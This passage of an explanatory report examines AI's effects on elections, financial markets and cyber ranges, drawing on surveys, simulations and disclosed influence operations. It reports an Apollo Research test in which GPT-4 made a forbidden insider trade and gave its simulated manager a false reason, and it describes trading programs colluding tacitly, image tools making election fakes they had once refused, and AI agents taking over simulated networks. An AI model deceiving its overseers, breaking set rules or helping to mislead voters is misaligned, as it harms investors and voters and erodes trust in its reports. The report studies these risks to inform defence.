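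Over 90% of the money spent on the AI-generated adverts supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, strategists from both parties said the adverts had made little difference. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, thought they were often too absurd to work. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, found none of them memorable, though he expected that by 2028 viewers would be unable to tell them from filmed adverts.

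These opinions are weak evidence about cause and effect. The president's party has lost seats in the House of Representatives in every midterm election but two since the Second World War, so heavy Republican spending was likely to back many losing candidates whatever the adverts contained. An advert that gained its candidate one point might decide a tied race, but nobody would notice its effect in a race he lost by four. For example, Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, won his Senate primary after an AI-made advert for his campaign showed his Republican opponent dancing with a Democrat. He and his supporters then used several deepfakes against the Democrat James Talarico, and Paxton lost. We cannot infer the adverts' effect from either result.

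Memory is also unreliable. One Texan told KPBS that he remembered thinking an advert was clearly fake but could recall nothing else about it. Viewers and strategists can only judge the adverts they recognise as AI-made, which will tend to be the clumsy ones.

A better test would have a campaign randomly assign similar districts to see either an AI-made advert or a filmed one, since without AI the campaign would still have spent the money on something. Even if the two persuaded equally well, AI could help by cutting costs. The advert maker Fred Davis estimates, according to IBTimes UK, that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. At the $100 per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues estimated for ordinary adverts, the $1.8 million saved would persuade 18,000 more voters. But Davis's example is an unusually expensive scene, and a backlash could cancel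 the gain. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 73% of respondents considered AI-made images or video in political adverts unacceptable. It also reports that a New York University centre suggested such adverts are better at raising money and getting supporters to vote than at changing anyone's choice.

### Chatbots as a source of election information

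*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the midterms, though that is still more than 20 million people. Most political questions to chatbots are factual, such as when the election is. Requests for advice on whom to vote for are much rarer.

Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots' answers to practical questions about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. About 92% to 95% of the answers were accurate, although some models refused to respond. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. At those rates, if 2 million people had each asked one such question, 100,000 to 160,000 would have received a wrong answer. Many of these errors would have been harmless, but a wrong deadline can stop someone from voting. Without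 a comparable test of search engines or advice from friends, it isn't clear whether chatbots left voters better or worse informed.

Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, tested how six chatbots responded to common disinformation, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voting by non-citizens. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). They made minor mistakes, however. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election worker would not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

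The results for images were much worse. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most got it wrong, sometimes about images they had generated themselves. When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, ChatGPT drew cartoons instead of realistic scenes. But Google's Gemini no longer added the visible watermark it had used in the spring, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

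The difference between text and images suggests that developers could do more about images, since they have evidently trained their chatbots to resist false claims in text. Such training would not stop someone who uses an open-weight model without it. The tests measured only what people could make, not whether voters saw or believed it.

### Fake journalists and a fake research centre

Foreign influence operations have the same difficulty reaching voters as the paid chatbot conversations in the persuasion experiments. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models. Ben Nimmo, the company's lead investigator, said AI had increased the volume of material and improved translations but had not solved the main problem, which was distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). That October, OpenAI disclosed an Iranian network that had written about the American and British elections.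 OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) traced the network's output to five websites and more than a dozen fake personas on X.

Investigators rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020. It runs from 1, for material that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for an operation that triggers a policy response or violence. None of the five operations of May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Two operations that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 scored much higher.

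The first operation came from Iran and used seven invented journalists who posed as Westerners. Almost 100 of their articles appeared from July 2025 onwards in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* reports that the operators gave ChatGPT drafts in English, had it edit them to suit each outlet, and used it to write the e-mails pitching them to editors. The articles were mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, with American politics a secondary subject. OpenAI could not establish who ran the operation or tie it to the Iranian government, but thought it looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*.

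AI seems to have made a real difference here. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets. But at least one outlet was easy to get into. The progressive site Daily Kos published one of the invented authors in a community section where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts beforehand. The operators also generated social media comments, which attracted little attention.

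The other operation, from Russia, ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles despise. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

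| When OpenAI disclosed it | Operation | Breakout Scale | Main use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 or below | Posts and comments |
| August 2026 | Russian, a fake expert institute | Low 3 | Posts that hid the writers' origin |
| October 2026 | Iranian, seven fake journalists | 4 | Editing articles and writing to editors |
| October 2026 | Russian, a fake research centre | 5 | Reports to superiors |

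The August entry is from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, which notes that most of the operation's posts drew few views.

The ratings have risen, but AI does not explain the whole rise. The operation with the highest score used ChatGPT mostly for internal paperwork, and its success came from deceived employees and a decades-old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. Its operators also took credit for events they had not caused. The scale measures how far material spreads, not how many people it persuades, and nobody has shown that either October operation changed a vote. However, OpenAI can detect only operations that use its own models, so it would miss a more careful group running an open-weight model on its own computers.

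### Manufactured consensus

A more ambitious use of AI would be to imitate a crowd. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and work across several platforms with little supervision. They argue that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If a few hundred fake members of a community, who seem unconnected, all drift towards the same view, the real members may conclude that most people agree and either change their minds or keep quiet. Some may then repeat the view themselves. Swarms could be harder to detect than older networks of fake accounts, which posted identical text at the same time, because each agent could have its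 own style and routine.

Small communities would be the easiest to take over. Suppose a local forum has 200 members who each post once a day, and an operator adds 20 personas who each post five times a day. The personas make up 9% of the accounts but write a third of the posts. On a platform with millions of users, the same 20 would write a negligible share. To do the same in forums with 2 million members in total, the operator would need 200,000 personas across 10,000 forums, and all of them would have to get past the platforms' checks on new accounts. Language models make the posts easy to write, but they don't supply phone numbers or years of account history.

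The best evidence from before language models suggests that such operations do little to change voters' minds. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran a large network of Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady et al., 2023) combined surveys of about 1,500 Americans with records of the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it went to strong Republicans, who had little reason to change their vote. People who saw more of the Russian posts did not change measurably more than others in their attitudes, polarisation or voting. Brookings adds that users saw 25 times as many posts from national news and media as from the Russian accounts.

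The study found no measurable change, but it could have missed a small one, and fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the presidency in 2016. It also covered only Twitter and one Russian effort, leaving out the theft and publication of Democratic Party e-mails. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI would remove. But more posts would have little effect if they still went to the same committed 1%. The swarm argument therefore depends on agents being better than people at finding undecided voters and winning their trust, which no field study has tested.

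*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on the risks in Africa, reports that researchers have no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. It predicts that mixed operations will come first, with people supplying local knowledge, accounts and judgement while AI supplies volume and translation. The two operations in OpenAI's October report fit that description. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, since a good swarm would be hard to recognise.

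The Africa paper also points out that a swarm does not need to reach most voters directly. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, officials and radio hosts who set the agenda for everyone else. If those people mistake a fabricated online majority for public opinion, they may report it as such to listeners who never saw the posts. Eady and colleagues' method, which matches users to the posts in their feeds, would miss this influence.

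### Registers, results pages and ballots

The systems an intruder could attack to falsify the vote itself are separate, and some are much better protected than others. Voter registers are the most exposed, because officials have to use and update them over ordinary networks. In 2016 Russian military hackers broke into the register in Illinois and copied records on hundreds of thousands of voters. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that they had changed or deleted any. If they had, voters would have faced long queues and confusion at polling stations. American law lets people whose names are missing cast a provisional ballot, which officials count after confirming that the person is eligible. Deleting names in one party's strongholds could still reduce its vote, because some people would leave without voting.

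A results page only displays totals that officials hold elsewhere. Before Ukraine's presidential election of May 2014, hackers got into the election commission's network and prepared a false result showing the far-right candidate Dmytro Yarosh winning with 37%. Technicians removed it shortly before it was due to appear, but Russian state television broadcast the false figures anyway. The official count came from paper ballots. Yarosh had received about 1%.

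Risk-limiting audits are the main defence against altered counting machines. Suppose an intruder alters the scanners in the earlier example of 5 million voters and a one-point lead. To reverse the result, the machines must misrecord at least 25,000 ballots, or 0.5% of the total. Officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machines' records:

chance of missing the fraud = (1 − share of ballots misrecorded)^(number of ballots checked)

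If 0.5% of ballots were recorded wrongly, enough to reverse a 1-point lead, a random sample of 600 would have a 0.995⁶⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of missing them all. If auditors find a mismatch, they check more ballots, and if necessary count them all. For a lead of 0.1 points, the share of wrong records needed to reverse the result falls to 0.05%, and the same assurance takes about 6,000 ballots. The size of the electorate hardly affects the sample size, so the check takes little work even in a big state.

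The protection has gaps. Many American states check a fixed share of ballots or precincts instead, which can be too few in a close race. The protection also depends on the paper showing what the voter wanted. In some places, voters make their choices on a screen and a machine prints the ballot, so an intruder could change the printout. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Matthew Bernhard and colleagues, 2020) describes a mock election in which researchers secretly altered one choice on every printed ballot, and only 6.6% of participants told a poll worker. Most Americans mark their ballots by hand, which avoids this weakness. Some other countries rely more on software. Brazil's voting machines produce no paper ballot, and about half of Estonia's voters cast their votes online in 2023.

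AI that made break-ins easier would mainly threaten the registers and results pages, which thousands of local authorities run with small technical staffs. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that election security had improved vastly since 2016, but that the federal government had since withdrawn much of the training, free services and sharing of warnings it used to offer. He said many local officials no longer trusted the government enough to accept such help again.

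### Distrust that needs no false vote

An accurate count settles an election only if the losing party accepts it. KPBS cites a University of California, San Diego survey in which about 61% of Americans, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats, were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. Such widespread concern may itself be harmful, although it falls far short of rejecting the result.

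Fakes also make it easier to deny real events. The Atlantic Council describes fears of a "liar's dividend", in which a public figure dismisses genuine evidence of wrongdoing as AI-made. In August 2024 Donald Trump made a related claim, falsely saying that AI had produced the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies. Exposing a foreign operation can also spread doubt, as the manipulation itself does, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure for this reason.

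Spreading suspicion that the other side cheated is the easiest way to damage an election. It does not require access to voting systems or a message that persuades undecided voters, because a candidate's supporters are already inclined to believe it. The effect can last for years. Romania is the clearest case of suspicion, rather than hacking, overturning an election. Officials had recounted the first-round ballots by hand, and the court had confirmed the totals four days before it cancelled the vote. Romanians still argue about whether the court protected the election or damaged it.

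AI's share of the blame is hard to measure and so far probably small. Norden pointed out that the American president and his administration repeat many falsehoods about elections, which reach far more people than any fake persona. After the 2020 election, two years before ChatGPT existed, officials in Georgia counted about 5 million paper ballots by hand. They found several thousand ballots that counties had left out of the first totals, but the winner did not change. Most Republican voters nationally still told pollsters that Joe Biden had not won legitimately.

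## Simulated markets, trading agents and false news

AI could disrupt a stock market in three ways. AI traders might react alike and all sell at once. They might learn to manipulate prices or to hold back from competing with one another. Outsiders might use AI to break into financial firms or to spread false news, which can do damage once enough traders act on it. Economists have studied the first two mainly in simulations, partly because trading firms keep their programs secret. False news and break-ins have a longer record of real cases, but few of them involved AI.

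### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding can make sense when prices adjust slowly, but it tends to lose money when they adjust quickly. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, and each trader privately receives a hint about its value that is right 70% of the time. Two traders have bought, which suggests that both their hints pointed to $100, but a third trader's hint points to $0. Her hint cancels out one of theirs, leaving a 70% chance that the share is worth $100. If the price is still $50, she should ignore her hint and buy. If the first two purchases have pushed the price up to $84, she should sell, because the share is worth only $70 on average.

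Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) ran classic herding experiments on language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They found that the models made more rational decisions than people, relying mostly on their private information and less on market trends. Wider use of AI investment advice might therefore lead to fewer bubbles. A few months earlier, Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of bank supervision, had warned that generative AI could lead to herding, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025).

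The result depended partly on the instructions. Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd when herding was the right choice by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. An investment firm would presumably give its agents a similar instruction. The models had also inherited some human biases. Liu noted in slides on *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that, in theory, a program might either show less bias than people or reproduce theirs.

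In experiments, language models have also seemed less prone than people to price bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested them in a type of laboratory market where human traders often bid an asset far above its known value before the price collapses. The models mostly kept the price close to that value. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cautions that this stability may come from a lack of variety among the agents. Its experiments include markets that mix different models, because traders who adapt to one another can make a market unstable even if each type looks sensible alone. This related work does not repeat Hansen and Lee's experiment, so their finding still needs an independent check.

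None of this rules out the meltdown Thomas imagines, in which similar systems all misread one headline. Hansen and Lee's traders could rely on private information because the experiment gave them some, but a thousand copies of a model reading the same headline have none. Suppose 1,000 traders each have a 10% chance of mistaking a headline for bad news. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 sell and the other 900 can buy from them. If they all use one model and make the same mistake, there is a 90% chance that none of them sell and a 10% chance that all 1,000 try to sell at once.

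### Thirty investors in one fund

A simulation published by the European Central Bank offers some evidence on whether identical AI investors act identically. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) summarised the results in May, and the longer paper, *Ex Machina*, gives the simulation's rules. The views are those of the four economists, not the bank.

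They simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could either withdraw their money at once or wait. Somebody who withdrew received $1 for certain. To pay out each dollar, the fund had to sell assets worth $1.25, so every withdrawal hurt those who stayed:

payoff from staying = (50 − 1.25 × number who leave) ÷ (50 − number who leave) × 2 × economic strength

Economic strength ranged from 0.4 to 1. Below 0.5 it was always better to leave, and above roughly 0.77 it was always better to stay. In between, the best choice depended on what everyone else would do, as in a bank run. At 0.6, for example, staying paid $1.20 if nobody left but only $0.79 if the other 29 left.

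Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest rewards. The others were separate copies of R1, an open-weight language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

When the fund could not default, the Q-learning investors all left if economic strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was higher. The researchers then added default risk without changing the average return. At a strength of 0.8, for example, the fund had an 80% chance of doubling its money and a 20% chance of paying nothing. If nobody left, staying was worth $1.60 on average, against $1 for leaving. The language models behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning investors came to strongly favor leaving, even when the economy was strong enough that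 staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

The cause was the way they learned. After each round in which a program stayed, it updated its estimate of the value of staying to 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the latest payoff, so a default cut the estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row would reduce it from $1.60 to $0.94, less than the certain $1. At a strength of 0.8, the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but each training run had about 20,000 rounds at each level of strength. Once the estimate fell below $1, the program left every time except in random experiments, which became rarer as training went on, so the estimate was seldom corrected. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

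The size of the effect probably depends on settings that a real firm would adjust. If the latest payoff counted for 1% of the estimate instead of 10%, the same fall would take 47 defaults in a row. A firm that kept losing money by abandoning sound investments would have good reason to look for such a fix.

The language models were harder to predict when economic conditions were middling. At a strength of 0.55, some copies reasoned that the others would see the benefit of staying, and stayed. Others assumed that the rest would leave or split evenly, and left. They disagreed even though all had identical instructions and the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero. This is mildly reassuring about Thomas's scenario, because it shows that copies of a model don't always act together. But they disagreed only where the game had no single right answer. When the economy was clearly weak,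 all 30 left, so a clearly bad headline might well make them unanimous too.

Private information made the language models more predictable. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of economic strength, they all adopted the same kind of rule and left if the estimate fell below a threshold. In one trial, 16 left and 14 stayed purely because their estimates differed. With the less accurate estimates, the Q-learning investors still left too often.

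### How two trading programs learn not to compete

Reinforcement learning can also make traders too cautious with one another, at other investors' expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a new asset appears every period. Two informed traders know what it will be worth at the end of the period. Some traders place random orders, and others ignore the news and buy more when the price falls below the asset's usual value. A dealer sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the informed and random traders, but not who placed them.

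The more the informed traders buy, the more they push up the price they have to pay. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each unit that the two of them buy raises the price by $1. If both buy 3 units, the price rises by $6, and each makes a profit of $6 on each unit, or $18 in all. The other combinations work out as follows:

| | Second trader buys 3 | Second trader buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
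| **First trader buys 3** | $18 each | First $15, second $20 |
| **First trader buys 4** | First $20, second $15 | $16 each |

Whatever the other does, buying 4 pays more, so two traders who look only one period ahead end up with $16 each. Human traders might agree in secret to buy 3. The researchers replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs, which could not communicate and had no information about whom they were trading against. Each program kept an estimate of how well every order size paid in every situation. A situation consisted of the last period's price and asset value and the current asset value. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs learned to hold back in four stages:

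1. At first they choose orders at random. Large orders do well against a random opponent, so both programs rate them highly.
2. As random choices become rarer, both place large orders at the same time. Profits fall to the competitive level, and the ratings of large orders fall with them.
3. Occasional experiments reveal that small orders pay better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Both programs settle on small orders, which keeps price moves moderate, so the same situation keeps returning.
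4. After a large price move, large orders still have the best rating. Both programs switch to them, usually for a period or two, and then go back to small ones.

The fourth stage works as a punishment, although nobody designed it. In the example, a program that buys 4 gains $2 once but then loses $2 in every period of retaliation, so two such periods leave it with a net loss.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by pushing the price with unexpected outside orders. A push worth 0.25% of a program's typical order had no effect on average, but pushes of 2.5% or more made both programs trade aggressively in the next period. When the programs could see the past price, they earned about 10% more than competitive traders would, which was around three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. The extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed that information, which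 is strong evidence that the price let the programs coordinate without communicating directly.

When heavy random trading made the price too noisy for each program to detect what the other did, the programs still earned extra profits. A large order loses a lot of money when random traders happen to buy at the same time. After a few such losses, a program lowers its estimate of large orders and stops trying them, so the estimate is never corrected. If good luck makes an estimate too high, the program keeps using that order and eventually corrects the estimate. This resembles the hot stove effect, but here caution is profitable, unlike for the fund investors, because each program gains from the other's restraint. Retaliation played no part, since the other program did not respond when the researchers forced one to trade aggressively. They call this collusion through "artificial stupidity",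 and call the mechanism that relies on retaliation collusion through "artificial intelligence".

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say their programs had no agreement or intent. The objection is fair for the second mechanism, since two programs that make the same mistake have not coordinated, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter definition might exclude it. The objection is weaker for the first, because retaliation keeps profits high there. Other investors lose money in both cases. Regulators enforcing competition law mostly look for communication or shared intent, so they could struggle to act against either mechanism.

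It's unclear how often this could happen in a real market. The main experiments had only two informed traders, and the extra profit shrank when the researchers added more. In the March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues called the work qualitative and a proof of concept, and noted that all their programs used the same algorithm, which makes collusion easier but isn't essential to it. The programs also learned very slowly, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period a second during American trading hours, that is between three and more than 8,000 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but it would have to guess how its rivals' programs behave.

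Even if collusion of this kind happens, it is unlikely to cause a market crash. It makes prices less accurate and trading more expensive, and other investors pay that cost a little at a time. It could indirectly make a crash worse, because prices fall further when somebody has to sell in a market where it is hard to trade, as in May 2010.

An AI agent might also break market rules without long training. In 2023 Apollo Research, a London AI safety organisation, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio, pressed it for better results and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. Although it had been told that insider trading was forbidden, the model often bought the shares and then gave its simulated manager a false reason. This fits Stuart Russell's worry about agents that trade on inside information. But GPT-4 is an old model, and a few illegal trades would be a police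 matter but would not threaten the market.

### What the simulations leave out

Real funds have defences that the simulated fund lacked. Many European funds can charge departing investors for the cost of selling assets. If the charge covered the full cost, withdrawals would no longer reduce the payoff from staying, so investors would have no reason to leave just because others might. In a crisis, however, a fund may not know what its assets will sell for, so the charge may be too low. Funds can also suspend withdrawals, though this may frighten investors in similar funds.

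The simulated markets also had no trading halts. Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, which Anand and colleagues suggest as one way to curb a rush to sell. No one in the simulations could switch off a program that was behaving strangely, either. Switching programs off usually helps, but in 2010 many firms did so at once, which made the fall in some shares worse.

The simulations also make markets look too safe because the simulated investors do not borrow, whereas many real traders do. A fund with $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money loses half its own money if its investments fall by 5%, and its lenders may then force it to sell. Those sales push prices down further and may force other funds to sell too, whether or not AI made the first sale.

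It isn't clear how much real trading the experiments describe. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. For years, people have quoted similar figures for all automated trading, much of which follows fixed rules, so the share done by programs that learn is probably lower. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (September 2026), a study of simulated financial crises, states that its results are not forecasts of real ones.

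No regulator appears to have publicly traced a real market disruption to a language model or a self-taught trading program. The programs involved in the 2010 crash and at Knight Capital followed fixed rules. News about AI has moved prices a great deal, as when Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025 after DeepSeek's cheap models raised doubts about demand for chips, but that fall came from investors changing their minds about the company. AI's part in smaller disruptions could easily go unnoticed, because investigators can't tell from a record of orders whether a person, a fixed rule or a learning program chose them. After a large crash, they would question the firms involved and would probably find out whether AI had played a part.

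### The Pentagon image and the tariff headline

False news has moved real markets, at least briefly. On the morning of 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and the S&P 500 fell by about 0.3%. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called this possibly the first case of an AI-generated image moving the market. According to TweakTown's *AI photo of Pentagon explosion causes panic and stock market dip*, an account called @DeItaone shared the claim at 10:06, and the market was down 0.26% four minutes later. The local fire department denied the claim just before 10:30, and Kertscher's *Fake photo used in claim* pointed out that the building in the picture did not look like the Pentagon.

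The disturbance lasted only a few minutes, according to The New Arab's *Fake image Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*. DW reports that gold and government bonds rose as investors looked for safety, and that markets were back to normal within a couple of hours. It puts the fall in share values at around $500 billion, which looks about five times too high. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion at the time, so a 0.3% fall would be about $100 billion.

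The image moved prices less than the false Associated Press tweet of 2013, which contained no picture. The tweet came from the news agency's own account, which probably mattered more than any image could. The dip after the image appeared also offered little profit to a manipulator. A $10 million bet on a fall in the index would have made at most $30,000, and only if it was closed at the lowest point.

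Single companies are easier targets. In August 2000 a 23-year-old Californian, Mark Jakob, issued a fake press release saying that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, had resigned and that the company would restate its profits. The share price fell about 60% within minutes, before the exchange halted trading. Jakob made roughly $240,000 and went to prison. AI would make such a forgery more convincing and could add a cloned voice or a video, but Jakob moved the price without it. The difficult part now is keeping the profits without being caught.

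A single line of false news caused a far larger swing on 7 April 2025, when shares were falling sharply because of President Trump's new tariffs. Posts on X falsely reported that he was considering a 90-day pause. @DeItaone was again among the accounts that spread the claim, and the business channel CNBC repeated it on air. American shares gained more than $2 trillion in value within minutes, then lost most of it when the White House called the report fake. Trump announced a 90-day pause two days later.

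The claim worked because it was plausible, concerned a decision one man could make at any moment, and reached traders who were desperate for news. AI is good at producing many plausible claims, so it could help a manipulator try them until one succeeds. It could also help defenders, because a trading program can check a claim against official sources before acting on it, although the fastest traders profit by acting before anyone has checked.

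### Attacks on the firms behind the trades

A cyberattack can stop trading without changing what anyone thinks a share is worth. In August 2020, attackers flooded the New Zealand stock exchange's website with junk traffic. The trading system still worked, but investors could not read company announcements, so the exchange halted trading on four days in a row.

Settlement, the stage after a trade when the buyer's money and the seller's shares or bonds change hands, is a less visible target. On 8 November 2023, ransomware (malicious software that locks data until the victim pays) disabled systems at the American brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage could not settle trades in US government bonds normally, and staff reportedly sent trade details across Manhattan on a USB stick. It briefly owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that handles settlement in that market, and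 its parent company had to put in more money. Some trades failed to settle on time, but other firms took over much of the business and the bond market stayed open.

LockBit, the criminal group that claimed the ICBC attack, had also attacked the software company ION that January. Dozens of ION's customers had to process futures trades by hand, and the US regulator could not publish its usual weekly figures on traders' positions for several weeks. As far as anyone has shown, neither attack needed modern AI. In both cases the market kept functioning because most firms were still working and could take on extra business or switch to manual methods.

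An attack on a bank at the centre of the payment system would be harder to work around. Economists linked to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that if one of the five most active American banks could receive but not send payments for a day, an average of 38% of the rest of the banking network would run seriously short of money (*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022). The estimate does not account for other banks holding back payments to protect themselves, which would make the shortage worse, or for emergency lending by the central bank, which would ease it.

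### From a price fall to a financial crisis

A huge fall in share prices need not damage lending or payments. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss. Automatic selling strategies contributed to the crash. The Federal Reserve promised to lend to banks, which kept lending to brokers, and no recession followed. The crisis of 2008 lasted much longer because banks had lost money on mortgages, and halting trading could not reverse those losses.

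False news would therefore do most harm where it could make a fear come true, and a bank run is the clearest example. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Their fear had a sound basis, because the bank had lost a lot of money on its bonds and most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on government insurance. Savers below that limit have much less reason to run.

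Two British organisations, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, tested whether AI-made rumours could start a bank run. In early 2025 they showed bank customers fake stories and posts claiming that their money was unsafe. A third said they were extremely likely to move it, and another quarter or so said somewhat likely. As in the experiments on voters, the researchers guaranteed that people saw the message, and some who said they would move their money might not have done so. Outside the study, customers could also check with the bank or wait for a denial from the central bank. But customers of a bank already known to be in trouble would have less reason to believe the denial, and if enough of them withdrew their money, the rumour could bring down a bank that might otherwise have survived.

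## Tests of AI models on simulated networks and industrial controls

An attack on a bank, a voter register or a power company usually begins on ordinary office computers. In 2026 AI models became able to take over simulated office networks without human help, and some went on to reach industrial controls in a laboratory. This is a real change from a year earlier, but the tests fall well short of showing that AI could cause a blackout.

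### What a cyber range measures

On a cyber range, an AI agent gets an objective, some software tools and usually a starting point inside the network. It then has to complete a chain of steps, such as identifying the machines on the network, taking control of one and using it to reach the next. Researchers record how far it gets and how often it finishes. A range also tests whether a model can sustain a long operation and recover from its mistakes, which shorter exercises focused on single skills do not.

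The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3.

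Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and finished nine of 20 attempts between them, the second would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. A long chain also magnifies small differences in reliability. If every step is equally hard and a failed step ends the attempt:

chance of finishing = (chance of completing one step)^(number of steps)

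A model that finishes the attack 3 times in 10 then has a 96.3% chance of succeeding at each step, and one that finishes 6 times in 10 has a 98.4% chance. A gain of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the number of completed attacks.

On a monitored network, the risk of being caught also compounds with each step of an attack. AISI's ranges have no staff looking for intruders and lack much of the security software that companies use, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Suppose defenders had a 2% chance of noticing and ending the attack at each step. The newer version's 60% success rate would fall to about 31%, and with a 5% chance per step it would fall to about 12%. Nobody knows the real figure, which must vary greatly between companies. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after somebody had given it access.

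Each of the ten attempts on the range also began on a clean network, but a real company that notices a failed attempt may change its passwords and search for the intruder. Such a response matters less to a criminal who can move on to another victim than to someone who wants to black out a particular region.

In other ways the tests understate what models can do. AISI stopped each run after 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), while performance was still improving. AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks and tracks how long a task they can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time an expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by so much that the tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours, could barely measure their abilities.

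### Decoys and a simulated defender

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a set of ranges that anyone can download, some of which have defences. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of which were decoys that led nowhere. Separate tasks tested whether the systems could break in from outside through 110 flaws in 15 real web applications.

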